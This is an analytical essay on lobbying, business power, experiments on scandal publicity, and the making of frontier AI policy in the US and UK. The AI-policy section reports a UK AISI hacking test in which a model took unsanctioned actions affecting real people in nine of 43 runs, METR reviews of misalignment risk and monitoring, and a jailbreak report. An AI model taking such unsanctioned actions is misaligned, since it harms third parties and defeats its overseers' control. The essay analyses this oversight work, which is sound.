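In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) selected issues at random to avoid focusing on famous cases. They sampled organisations from the lobbying reports filed with Congress, which made busier organisations more likely to be selected. They then asked a staff lobbyist at each organisation which federal issue he or she had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for about four years.

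They sorted the participants into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same result, whether or not they worked together. About 40 per cent of the advocates were government officials. The sample is weighted towards issues that involve Congress rather than lawsuits and minor regulations, and it leaves out any question kept so far off the agenda that no lobbyist was working on it.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
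|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

After four years, policy had not changed on nearly six in ten issues. Where it had, the change was significant about twice as often as it was modest, which fits the budget pattern. But classifying changes as modest or significant was a matter of judgement, and one of the people making those judgements had helped to invent the theory.

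#### What money predicted

The side with more money did not win much more often than its opponents. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 per cent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 per cent.

Wealthy organisations often had poor allies, and everyone on a side wins or loses together. A well-funded campaign also tends to bring out well-funded opponents. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance of resources. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of these and lost one. Challengers had the advantage on the other twelve and got some change on five, about the same rate as for contested issues generally.

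Money had a larger role in a statistical model that allowed for other influences. Defenders' estimated chance of success over two years was 76 per cent if their side was fairly poor relative to its opponents and 94 per cent if it was fairly rich. For challengers, the same difference raised the chance of any change from 17 to 32 per cent, but this effect had disappeared by the fourth year. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014), studies of state legislatures have also found more direct effects of money on the progress of bills.

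The most important qualification is that existing policy already reflects earlier victories, so a rich industry can lose half its current battles and remain far ahead. Baumgartner and colleagues make this point about student loans, where the system favoured banks long before the study began. Their results show that money seldom buys a *change* in policy, but they don't measure how much it shaped policy before 1999.

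The president had more influence on policy change than money did. The estimated chance that defenders of an existing policy would preserve it for two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent when the administration wanted change. For example, drug companies had more resources than the groups that wanted cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa, and Congress dropped a provision for these drugs from a trade bill. President Clinton then put the provision into effect by executive order.

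#### Attention and change

The researchers measured each issue's salience by its coverage in Congress and the news media, and found almost no correlation with policy change (0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four). Taken at face value, this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win by attracting attention.

The researchers' own counts are somewhat more encouraging. Policy changed on 21 of the 64 issues with low or moderate salience (33 per cent) and on 19 of the 34 with high or very high salience (56 per cent). A gap that large would be fairly unlikely by chance, but it depends on where one divides the scale. Their own test across all four levels found no significant relationship. The causation could also run the other way, because reporters follow issues on which policy seems likely to change. Three of the four very prominent issues on which policy changed were major presidential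 initiatives.

The number of participants is a poor measure of how far a conflict has spread. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) compares two issues from a set of 98. Funding to screen newborns' hearing had 29 major participants and no active opponents. The plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had only eight major participants, but it became an issue in two presidential campaigns.

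The same paper does support Schattschneider on how the two sides behave. Defenders of existing policy lobbied less than challengers. For example, 23 per cent of defenders drafted legislative language, compared with 48 per cent of challengers. Defenders could wait, since about seven in ten got everything they wanted within two years, while fewer than one in five challengers did. More than a third of challengers said that a lack of attention or support had hurt them, twice the share among defenders.

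#### How rarely advocates redefined an issue

Baumgartner and colleagues compared the arguments people used at the first interviews with those used one to three years later. The terms of debate had shifted on four of the 98 issues, and on three of those the new argument was added to the old ones without replacing them. This result fits poorly with Baumgartner and Jones's theory, which gives a large role to new policy images.

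The only complete redefinition of an issue hurt the side seeking change. Telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported them and nobody organised against them. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with two votes against, but the Senate ran out of time. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and people in Washington had come to see the outdated luxury tax as $5 billion a year that the government needed, without any lobbyist persuading them.

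Advocates find redefining an issue hard because opponents respond and coalition partners have to agree on any new message. A lobbyist who brings a different argument every few months also loses credibility with the staff who relayed the last one.

The study could not detect slow change, though. Most of the issues were well advanced when it began, so their first images had already formed. The researchers mention the death penalty, where a focus on wrongful convictions took many years to displace older arguments. Nuclear power's image also took years to change. The finding is strong evidence against expecting a campaign to redefine an issue within one Congress, but much weaker evidence against the theory, which describes change over decades.

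### Quiet politics

While the lobbying study examined whether policy changed, Pepper Culpepper (2010) examined whether business got the policy it wanted. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, he writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". By salience he means how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues, which is not the same as how often newspapers mention it.

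Culpepper's main evidence is the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Some of these countries made it easy to buy a company against its managers' wishes, and others made it hard. Culpepper found that the rules in each country suited the managers of large firms, often despite substantial political opposition. Managers wanted different things in different countries, and policy differed accordingly. If parties had decided the rules, the differences should have followed elections instead.

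A blog review of the book, *Quiet politics*, describes how managers kept their defences against takeovers. Because voters took no interest, legislators and reporters deferred to the people who understood the subject. Governments also referred questions to committees on which those people sat. In 1997 a Dutch committee under a former chief executive drew up a voluntary code for companies. Pension funds and the stock exchange had seats on it, but unions did not. Companies largely ignored its forty recommendations, but managers kept their takeover defences, which were their first priority.

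Culpepper contrasted takeover law with executive pay. Voters could understand pay and were angry about it, so politicians had a reason to act and journalists to learn the details. Managers' expertise helped them much less than it did on takeover law. The comparison is persuasive, but the two issues differ in more than salience. Pay is simpler, and managers' obvious personal stake in it may make the public trust them less.

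### How firms adapt to noise

Culpepper drew most of his evidence from before the financial crisis, and firms have since had much more practice at fighting in public. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen 2021) introduces a set of studies in which people, sometimes including businesses, create salience.

After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, Swiss voters learned how much its managers had earned, and in 2013 a proposal against "fat-cat" salaries passed a referendum with 67.9 per cent despite business opposition. But voters soundly rejected another proposal, which would have raised inheritance tax, after business leaders warned that investment would leave the country. In Germany, banks that disliked new European capital requirements drew more public attention to the issue. They argued that small firms would find it harder to borrow, which won over other businesses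 and unions, and the European Union loosened the requirements.

The same kind of warning failed in Britain before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Supporters of leaving called it "Project Fear", and businesses could not give a united response because many smaller firms disagreed with the large ones. Division among firms seems to matter a great deal. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) cites research finding that British banks stopped defending their common interests after the crisis, once they saw that reform was coming and each tried to protect its own business model.

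Public attention to one subject may also leave quiet arrangements on others untouched. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary campaigned loudly on immigration and national identity and imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, while it kept making private bargains with German car manufacturers. Union leaders, like companies, can benefit from a lack of public attention. In Denmark, they struck deals with employers out of public view, until members who stood to lose found out and voted some of the deals down.

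Culpepper still thinks quiet politics persists. The later cases suggest a narrower version of his rule, in which publicity removes the advantages business gets from being the only source of expertise but leaves it with money, press contacts and the ability to threaten jobs. Whether those are enough depends on whether voters fear the firms more than the consequences of regulating them.

### Which fights become public

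All these comparisons share a problem, because people choose which disputes to widen, and some choose those they expect to win. American bankers had tried for decades to limit competition from credit unions, non-profit lenders with a friendly small-town image. One banking lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues that his organisation had realised "we could not win by going to the public". Business lobbyists who wanted tax cuts mostly worked on other things in President Clinton's last year and put their proposals forward when George W. Bush took office. A researcher who looked only at public campaigns would miss those that lobbyists had postponed.

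Other groups go public because they have already lost inside the policy community, as Schattschneider expected. Their campaigns will often fail, and the failures may reflect their weak position more than the effect of publicity.

Comparing public and private disputes overstates the effect of publicity if challengers publicise their promising disputes, and understates it if they publicise their poor ones. Suppose publicity always adds 10 percentage points to challengers' chance of winning, and that without it they would win 50 per cent of promising disputes and 10 per cent of poor ones. If they publicise only the promising disputes, they win 60 per cent of the public fights and 10 per cent of the private ones, so publicity appears to add 50 points. If they publicise only the poor ones, they win 20 per cent in public and 50 per cent in private, so publicity appears to lower their chance of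 winning by 30 points.

A mixture of promising and unpromising disputes can completely hide the effect of publicity. If three-eighths of the publicised disputes and five-eighths of the private ones are promising, challengers win 35 per cent of both, and a researcher would find no relationship between publicity and success. The weak correlation between salience and change in the 98 issues could therefore mean that attention does little, or that it helps challengers who were mostly losing.

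Defenders of existing policy also distort the results, because they seldom mobilise until a challenge looks dangerous. Disputes with many participants on both sides therefore include a large share of those in which the policy was already in trouble. Hojnacki and colleagues say they cannot tell whether attention or conflict came first. Researchers can adjust for money, party and the president's position, but not for a lobbyist's private estimate of her chances, which is often why a dispute became public.

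## Experiments on publicity and public demand for regulation

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign who sees the publicity, so a lobbyist's private estimate of her chances of success can't distort the comparison. But they can't randomly assign a national scandal, so each experiment tests only some of the steps from publicity to law. News coverage has to get people talking, people have to want stricter rules and care enough about them to act, and politicians have to respond.

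If publicity had an independent 50% chance of getting past each of these four stages, it would get past all four only one time in sixteen. Strong evidence for one stage is therefore compatible with the very weak overall relationship that the study of 98 lobbying issues found between attention and policy change.

### From news stories to public discussion

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded American news outlets to randomize when they published certain stories. They recruited 48 mostly small outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. In each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for publication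 and used the other as the comparison.

Publication led to about 13,166 extra social media posts on the policy area over the week, equal to 62.7 per cent of a normal day's volume. Spread over seven days, that is an increase of about 9 per cent. The effect was similar across parties, sexes and regions.

A few small outlets can therefore start noticeable discussion. But posts about immigration can come from either side, so counting them doesn't show which side gained. The outlets also had to choose subjects that would still be timely a week or two later, which ruled out breaking news, so the result applies better to planned journalism than to coverage of disasters and leaks.

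### From bank scandals to demand for rules

Culpepper and colleagues tested the next stage in their study of bank scandals. In early 2020 they surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and 17,474 of them returned for the experiment. Each person read one article and responded to six statements about bank regulation, such as that executives who take excessive risks should go to jail. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

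The comparison group read a neutral article about a company that wasn't a bank, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour. The other participants read one of five versions of a story about a real scandal at a large bank in their own country, such as Wells Fargo or Deutsche Bank.

| Version of the story | Rise in support for regulation |
|---|---:|
| The scandal alone | 0.10 |
| With comments from a left-wing party | 0.10 |
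| With comments from a right-wing party | 0.13 |
| With an account of banks' hold over regulators and politicians | 0.12 |
| With the experience of one victim | 0.11 |

All five effects are statistically significant, but they are small. A rise of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving up a full point and the rest not moving. A flattering article about the bank's chief executive had no significant effect.

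The differences between the versions are too small to mean anything. Taeku Lee, one of the researchers, told Grossmann that he had expected a victim's story to be much more powerful, partly because of his own experience as an organiser. Many campaigners presumably expect the same. But the researchers gave everyone an article to read, so the experiment would miss any effect a victim might have on whether a story gets into the news or whether people click on it.

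Outside Switzerland, the two party versions ended with almost the same policy proposal, so the results show only that naming a party doesn't spoil the effect when left and right agree. They don't show what happens when the parties take opposite sides.

#### A partial replication

Later in 2020 the researchers repeated the experiment with different banks and different scandals, using only the story about banks' hold over regulators and politicians. About 3,700 people read it and a similar number read a neutral article. The average effect fell to 0.06. Support for regulation rose by about 0.1 in Australia, France and Britain, but did not rise significantly in Germany or the United States, where scandal stories had raised it in the first round. In Switzerland neither round produced a significant effect.

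Culpepper and his co-authors attribute the American result to the heated election campaign that autumn and the German one to peculiarities of the article. They suggest that the Swiss were harder to persuade because they trusted their banks more. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results. If an election campaign can cancel the effect, that seriously limits the use of scandals to win votes.

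### From demand to importance and action

In 2023, Culpepper and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, with 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants first answered questions about their views. At least ten days later, half read a news article about the scandal and half read a neutral one about a retailer. Support for regulating technology companies, again on a scale from 1 to 5, rose in all four countries, by 0.32 in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. People on the left and right reacted alike.

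The share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 to 50 per cent among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, and from 53 to 63 per cent among progressives who read it. These figures compare the same people before and after reading, not readers with the comparison group, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

The article raised support for regulation by about 0.32 among people who had not been very angry at technology companies beforehand, compared with 0.13 among those who were already angry. That difference is encouraging for anyone trying to widen a conflict.

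Readers' ratings of how important the issue was to them personally also rose, by 0.44 points on a five-point scale across the four countries and by 0.55 in the United States. But participants rated technology regulation minutes after reading about it, and they didn't have to rank it against prices or health care, as voters in effect do when they choose a candidate.

The researchers also asked people how likely they were to sign a petition, contact a representative, join a protest or look for more information. Their stated willingness rose overall and in Germany and the United States, but did not rise significantly in France or Britain.

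The participants who came to see the issue as more important had previously shown little interest in acting on it and had unusually low trust in government. Culpepper and his colleagues take this as a sign that scandals get the attention of people who normally ignore politics. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the main results, because the researchers grouped people by how their answers changed rather than at random. People who happen to give unusually low answers in one survey also tend to give higher ones in the next, whatever they have read in between.

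Anger seems to be important. Reading the article raised it by 1.58 points, and in the researchers' statistical model it accounts for almost all of the other effects. But the article also gave readers new information, and the experiment didn't vary information and anger separately. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected readers independently of the original scandal. If it did, that would be useful for campaigners to know, since a company that breaks people's trust and goes unpunished makes an obvious case for new rules.

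### When the audience splits

Unlike banks and Facebook, Sam Bankman-Fried was strongly associated with a political party. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, and was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. Culpepper and Lee's team had already surveyed a panel of Americans and was waiting for a scandal. Soon after the collapse, the team surveyed 2,036 of them again, and two-thirds knew FTX had been in the news.

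People who knew about FTX were only slightly more in favour of regulating cryptocurrency than people who didn't, at 3.76 against 3.68 on a five-point scale. Although the overall difference was small, the parties were split. This split reversed in an experiment the team then ran in March and April 2023, in which 968 other Americans read either the same article about FTX or a neutral one about Office Depot.

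| Comparison | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Survey: people who knew about FTX against people who didn't | +0.19 | −0.21 |
| Experiment: people who read the FTX article against people who read a neutral one | No effect | +0.23 |

News sources probably explain much of the difference. Culpepper told Grossmann that left-leaning outlets presented FTX as a failure of regulation, while right-leaning outlets stressed the moral failings of its managers and Bankman-Fried's donations to Democrats. In a follow-up survey, 41 per cent of Republicans blamed individual moral failings and 14 per cent blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 18 and 31 per cent of Democrats. The article in the experiment combined both explanations and carried no publisher's logo, so Republicans read an argument for regulation that their usual sources had played down.

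The difference between the parties in the experiment should be treated with some caution, because the researchers had not predicted it. Democrats also started with an average score of 4.18, which left them less room to move than Republicans, who started at 3.78. The survey also calls for caution, because people had chosen their own news. Right-leaning people who learned about FTX from left-leaning outlets were about twice as likely to blame weak regulation as those who relied on right-leaning ones (26 against 12 per cent), but they may already have been more open to that view.

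In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had modelled global warming accurately in the late 1970s, although the company later stressed the uncertainty in public. In the interview with Grossmann, Culpepper describes an experiment in which people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States read about this. Afterwards, Europeans wanted more climate regulation and thought the issue more important. American Democrats also wanted more regulation, but Republicans did not, and neither group came to see climate change as more important. Culpepper gives no effect sizes, so these changes can't be compared with those in the other experiments.

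He explains the result by distinguishing "hard" issues, on which most people have no settled opinion, from "easy" ones, on which they react instinctively or follow their party. Bank rules and data privacy are hard issues, while American climate policy has become an easy one. He also thinks that Americans had less stored-up anger at oil companies than Europeans did.

If the distinction is right, a scandal is most useful before the parties have taken sides. The FTX scandal suggests that this period can be short. Cryptocurrency was about as hard an issue as one could find, yet partisan news outlets divided the audience within weeks. In Schattschneider's terms, they changed the direction of the conflict while its visibility was rising.

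### From public pressure to politicians

*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a demonstration. The items varied in how worthy, united, numerous and committed the protesters seemed, the four qualities that the sociologist Charles Tilly thought made protests powerful. These variations affected how important politicians considered the issue and what position they took on it. The size and unity of the protest had the largest effects.

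*Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* complicates this result. In it, 1,003 local politicians responded to scenarios that varied in how peaceful the protest was, how large it was, and how easily they could act on it. Peaceful protests got the most favourable reactions. Large protests had a more limited effect, mainly on what the politician's party would put on its agenda. The underlying argument is that politicians respond to protests they expect their own voters to support, so a large crowd of the other side's supporters would have little influence on them.

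Both experiments measured what politicians said they would think or do. In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart examined what happened after real demonstrations in Belgium between 1993 and 2000. Across 25 issues, protest affected attention to an issue in parliament, government and legislation to different degrees, partly through news coverage. The study was observational, and organisers may call a demonstration because an issue is already gaining attention.

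### Messages about AI risk

Campaigners on AI have argued for years about whether to talk to the public about extinction or about more familiar harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least persuasive in each, with actions such as signing a petition in mind.

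Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second, and existential risk last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

The method only ranks the messages against each other. Suppose a message appears 100 times, and people choose it as the best 30 times and as the worst 20 times. A simple score would be (30 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.10. If all 18 messages became twice as persuasive, people would still have to choose a best and a worst, so the scores could stay the same. The study also had no comparison group that saw no message, so the top message might persuade hardly anybody to act, or even the bottom one might persuade some people.

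A theme's rank also depends on the wording of three sentences. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. People also may not know what would move them. Lee was wrong about victims despite years of experience, and the survey participants were guessing about themselves. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

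Trippenbach and her or his co-authors go on to give advice that this test didn't measure.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with jobs, children and relationships, then steer the resulting pressure towards safety testing, independent audits, liability and transparency rules, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that this "spillover" isn't guaranteed and that a campaign could stall at something like age limits for chatbots. They also suggest that people tend to avoid reminders of death and find extinction too abstract, but their evidence for this comes from research on other subjects.

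Their search data offer some support for starting with concrete harms. Worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025. They then rose, along with searches about suicides linked to chatbots, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. This fits the possibility that an individual tragedy draws an audience even if it adds little once people are reading.

The ranking is reasonable evidence that extinction is a poor way to open a message to most Americans. It is weak evidence that such messages may be counterproductive, since nobody measured whether they put people off. It also doesn't show whether people who join a campaign over jobs would support rules on catastrophic risk. Schattschneider's account of displacement gives a reason to doubt that they would, because newcomers bring their own priorities. A worker who wants protection from layoffs might be satisfied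 with a retraining fund and have no interest in testing dangerous models.

### Rebuttals, time and legislation

In the news experiments on banks, Facebook and FTX, participants gave their opinions immediately after reading. In the FTX study, the party split appeared again in a March 2023 survey, about four months after the bankruptcy, but respondents to that survey had chosen their own news and could keep hearing about the case.

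None of these experiments showed people a scandal and then the industry's reply. The flattering bank article had no significant effect by itself, but it might work differently as a response to bad news. Companies under attack usually respond, as Swiss business leaders did over inheritance tax. Single-article experiments could therefore overstate how much opinion change would last in a real political conflict, though they could also understate it because a real scandal may stay in the news for weeks.

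The step from public opinion to legislation is the least tested. Public concern about technology platforms produced little federal law. Democrats and Republicans overwhelmingly agreed that Bankman-Fried was guilty, but his downfall did not lead to a rush of cryptocurrency laws, partly because prosecutors could convict him under existing ones. Lee told Grossmann that the average effect across all scandals might be neither large nor clearly positive, and he and Culpepper deliberately study the exceptions.

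A more direct test would borrow King, Schneer and White's method. Local news outlets in randomly chosen legislative districts could cover a regulatory problem while outlets elsewhere waited, and researchers could then compare how the legislators voted. The test would need many districts and a bill that came to a vote.

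## Who makes frontier AI policy: evidence from official and lobbying records

A publicity campaign can only break open a policy community that is closed, and frontier AI policy is hard to classify as closed or open. A handful of officials and company staff decided how the US government examines the most capable models before release. But hundreds of organisations lobby on AI, and the insiders attack one another far more openly than the technicians who ran the British fire service did.

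### The government institutes

Government testing of frontier models began as a private arrangement. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. NIST's testing body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that many other leading labs have since joined the voluntary testing. According to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, the national cyber director, Sean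 Cairncross, has told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations. Value the Markets is a small financial news site, so this claim needs better confirmation.

Britain set up its own institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. It can't stop a company from releasing a model, and it needs the company's cooperation to test one thoroughly. In the summer of 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Despite its dependence on companies, AISI published the findings on 4 August, even though they embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic because AISI staff had deliberately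 left the internet connection on.

An institute that mainly wanted to please the labs probably would not have published this. But an outsider could not have run the same test without Anthropic's help, so the public depends on the institute to find and disclose such problems.

People also move between the labs and the bodies that test them. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, became head of safety at the American institute in 2024, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of Cédric O, a French digital minister who became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral.

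These individual cases are much weaker evidence than Fellmeth's count of where ICC commissioners went after leaving office. They also have an innocent explanation, since most people who know how to test a frontier model learned at a lab. But it is hard for anyone else to enter a field when the same few hundred people can staff both sides.

### Evaluators who need permission

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has closer access to the labs than almost any other outsider, but it has to negotiate the terms with them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because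 the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The three reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after its comments but did not change their conclusions.

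METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had different terms and a less open result. It covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

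Reports on frontier AI can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

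The bank comparison fails on the point Gyges raises, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. But Gyges's conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check is too strong. METR's reviewers published criticism that Anthropic had the power to suppress, and other people can now use it. However, METR can't force Anthropic to act on the criticism or to renew METR's access.

### The early-access framework

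The strongest evidence that a closed circle makes frontier AI policy is a set of rules the public has not seen. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cyber defence, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the companies and the government select together. The order explicitly does not create mandatory licensing.

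The choice of the NSA follows from the policy image. If a frontier model is seen mainly as a potential hacking tool, intelligence and cyber specialists are the obvious people to judge it, and there is little reason to involve economists or civil rights lawyers. The Congressional Research Service describes such a shift, from the concern with AI safety in President Biden's rescinded 2023 order towards security. NIST, which made the first testing agreements, now has only a consulting role in the framework. In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House described the new order even more narrowly, as a way to protect critical infrastructure, and denied that it was overseeing all new models.

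Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft of the White House's AI framework. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a law blog, writes that the three reportedly submitted joint edits. On 4 August the White House invited a wider group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia, to a meeting about the finished framework. But a source told Nolan for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. Smaller labs worry that customers will prefer models with the government's apparent approval.

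The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thought a voluntary scheme would never suit them. The exclusion might help open-weight developers by sparing them a review, or hurt them by denying them a seal of approval, and even the companies concerned can't tell which without seeing the text.

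#### Sixty pages, all withheld

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. It sued on 1 September to learn what the framework contained, which companies took part and what law authorised it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that even then almost nobody knew what was in the framework.

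The two sides agreed in September on a narrower request. But officials then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of the court papers, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), describes what they withheld.

| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
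|---|---:|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May, which officials cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners for particular models | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The whole rulebook is seven pages long, and the list of people allowed early access to a model is in private messages to the labs. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

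### What the secrecy protects

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If the NSA published its test, a developer could train a model to fall just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which abilities American officials fear most. Thieves could learn from a list of trusted partners which firms hold an unreleased model. Companies are also more likely to hand over a valuable model if they trust the government not to leak its details. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding such details could attract attackers. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence concerns safety as well as profit, since publishing a faster way to do AI research could speed up every lab.

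The need for expertise gives officials another reason to keep the group small. Few people can judge whether a hacking test measures what it should, and those who can often work for the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that regulators are especially prone to capture when an industry innovates rapidly and its companies have superior information and concentrated resources. It names AI tools as a prime example.

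These reasons justify secret tests and results much better than secret rules. Bank supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential, but anyone can read the capital requirements. The executive order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework. When Axios asked about the framework, an official said only that the White House did not have to broadcast it just because it was unclassified. By October the government was claiming that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any passage fit to publish. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it is hard to believe that the government could safely publish nothing about who may apply, how long a review lasts or how a company can object.

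More importantly, the order cites no statute. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without one. A voluntary scheme may not need one, but whether this scheme is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses to take part.

### Government coercion

On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but it forced the company to withdraw the models from everyone. Commerce allowed the models to return on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and officials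 acted without a formal test or any agreed threshold for danger.

OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June. It told customers that the government had requested the limited release, and it launched the model widely only after officials agreed in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. Conner wrote both that article and the one in Lawfare, and he works for a think tank that opposes the administration. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. His case rests mainly on the sequence of events, which nobody disputes, but OpenAI might have agreed to a limited launch even without Anthropic's example.

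This episode is strong evidence against capture, because an industry that controlled its regulator would not lose its most advanced products for nearly three weeks. The Defense Department had also been fighting Anthropic since February over whether to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a dispute that went to federal court.

The episode is much weaker evidence against closure, because a few officials made the decision quickly, apparently on one company's information, and neither Congress nor the public took part. It does count against one feature of a closed policy community, the expectation that every member gains by staying inside. Anthropic helped edit the framework the same summer that the government took its products off the market.

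### Lobbyists, Congress and the European code

Many people outside this circle also lobby on AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. About 85 per cent of them worked for companies or business associations, but only about a fifth represented the technology industry. The campaign-finance group OpenSecrets counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023.

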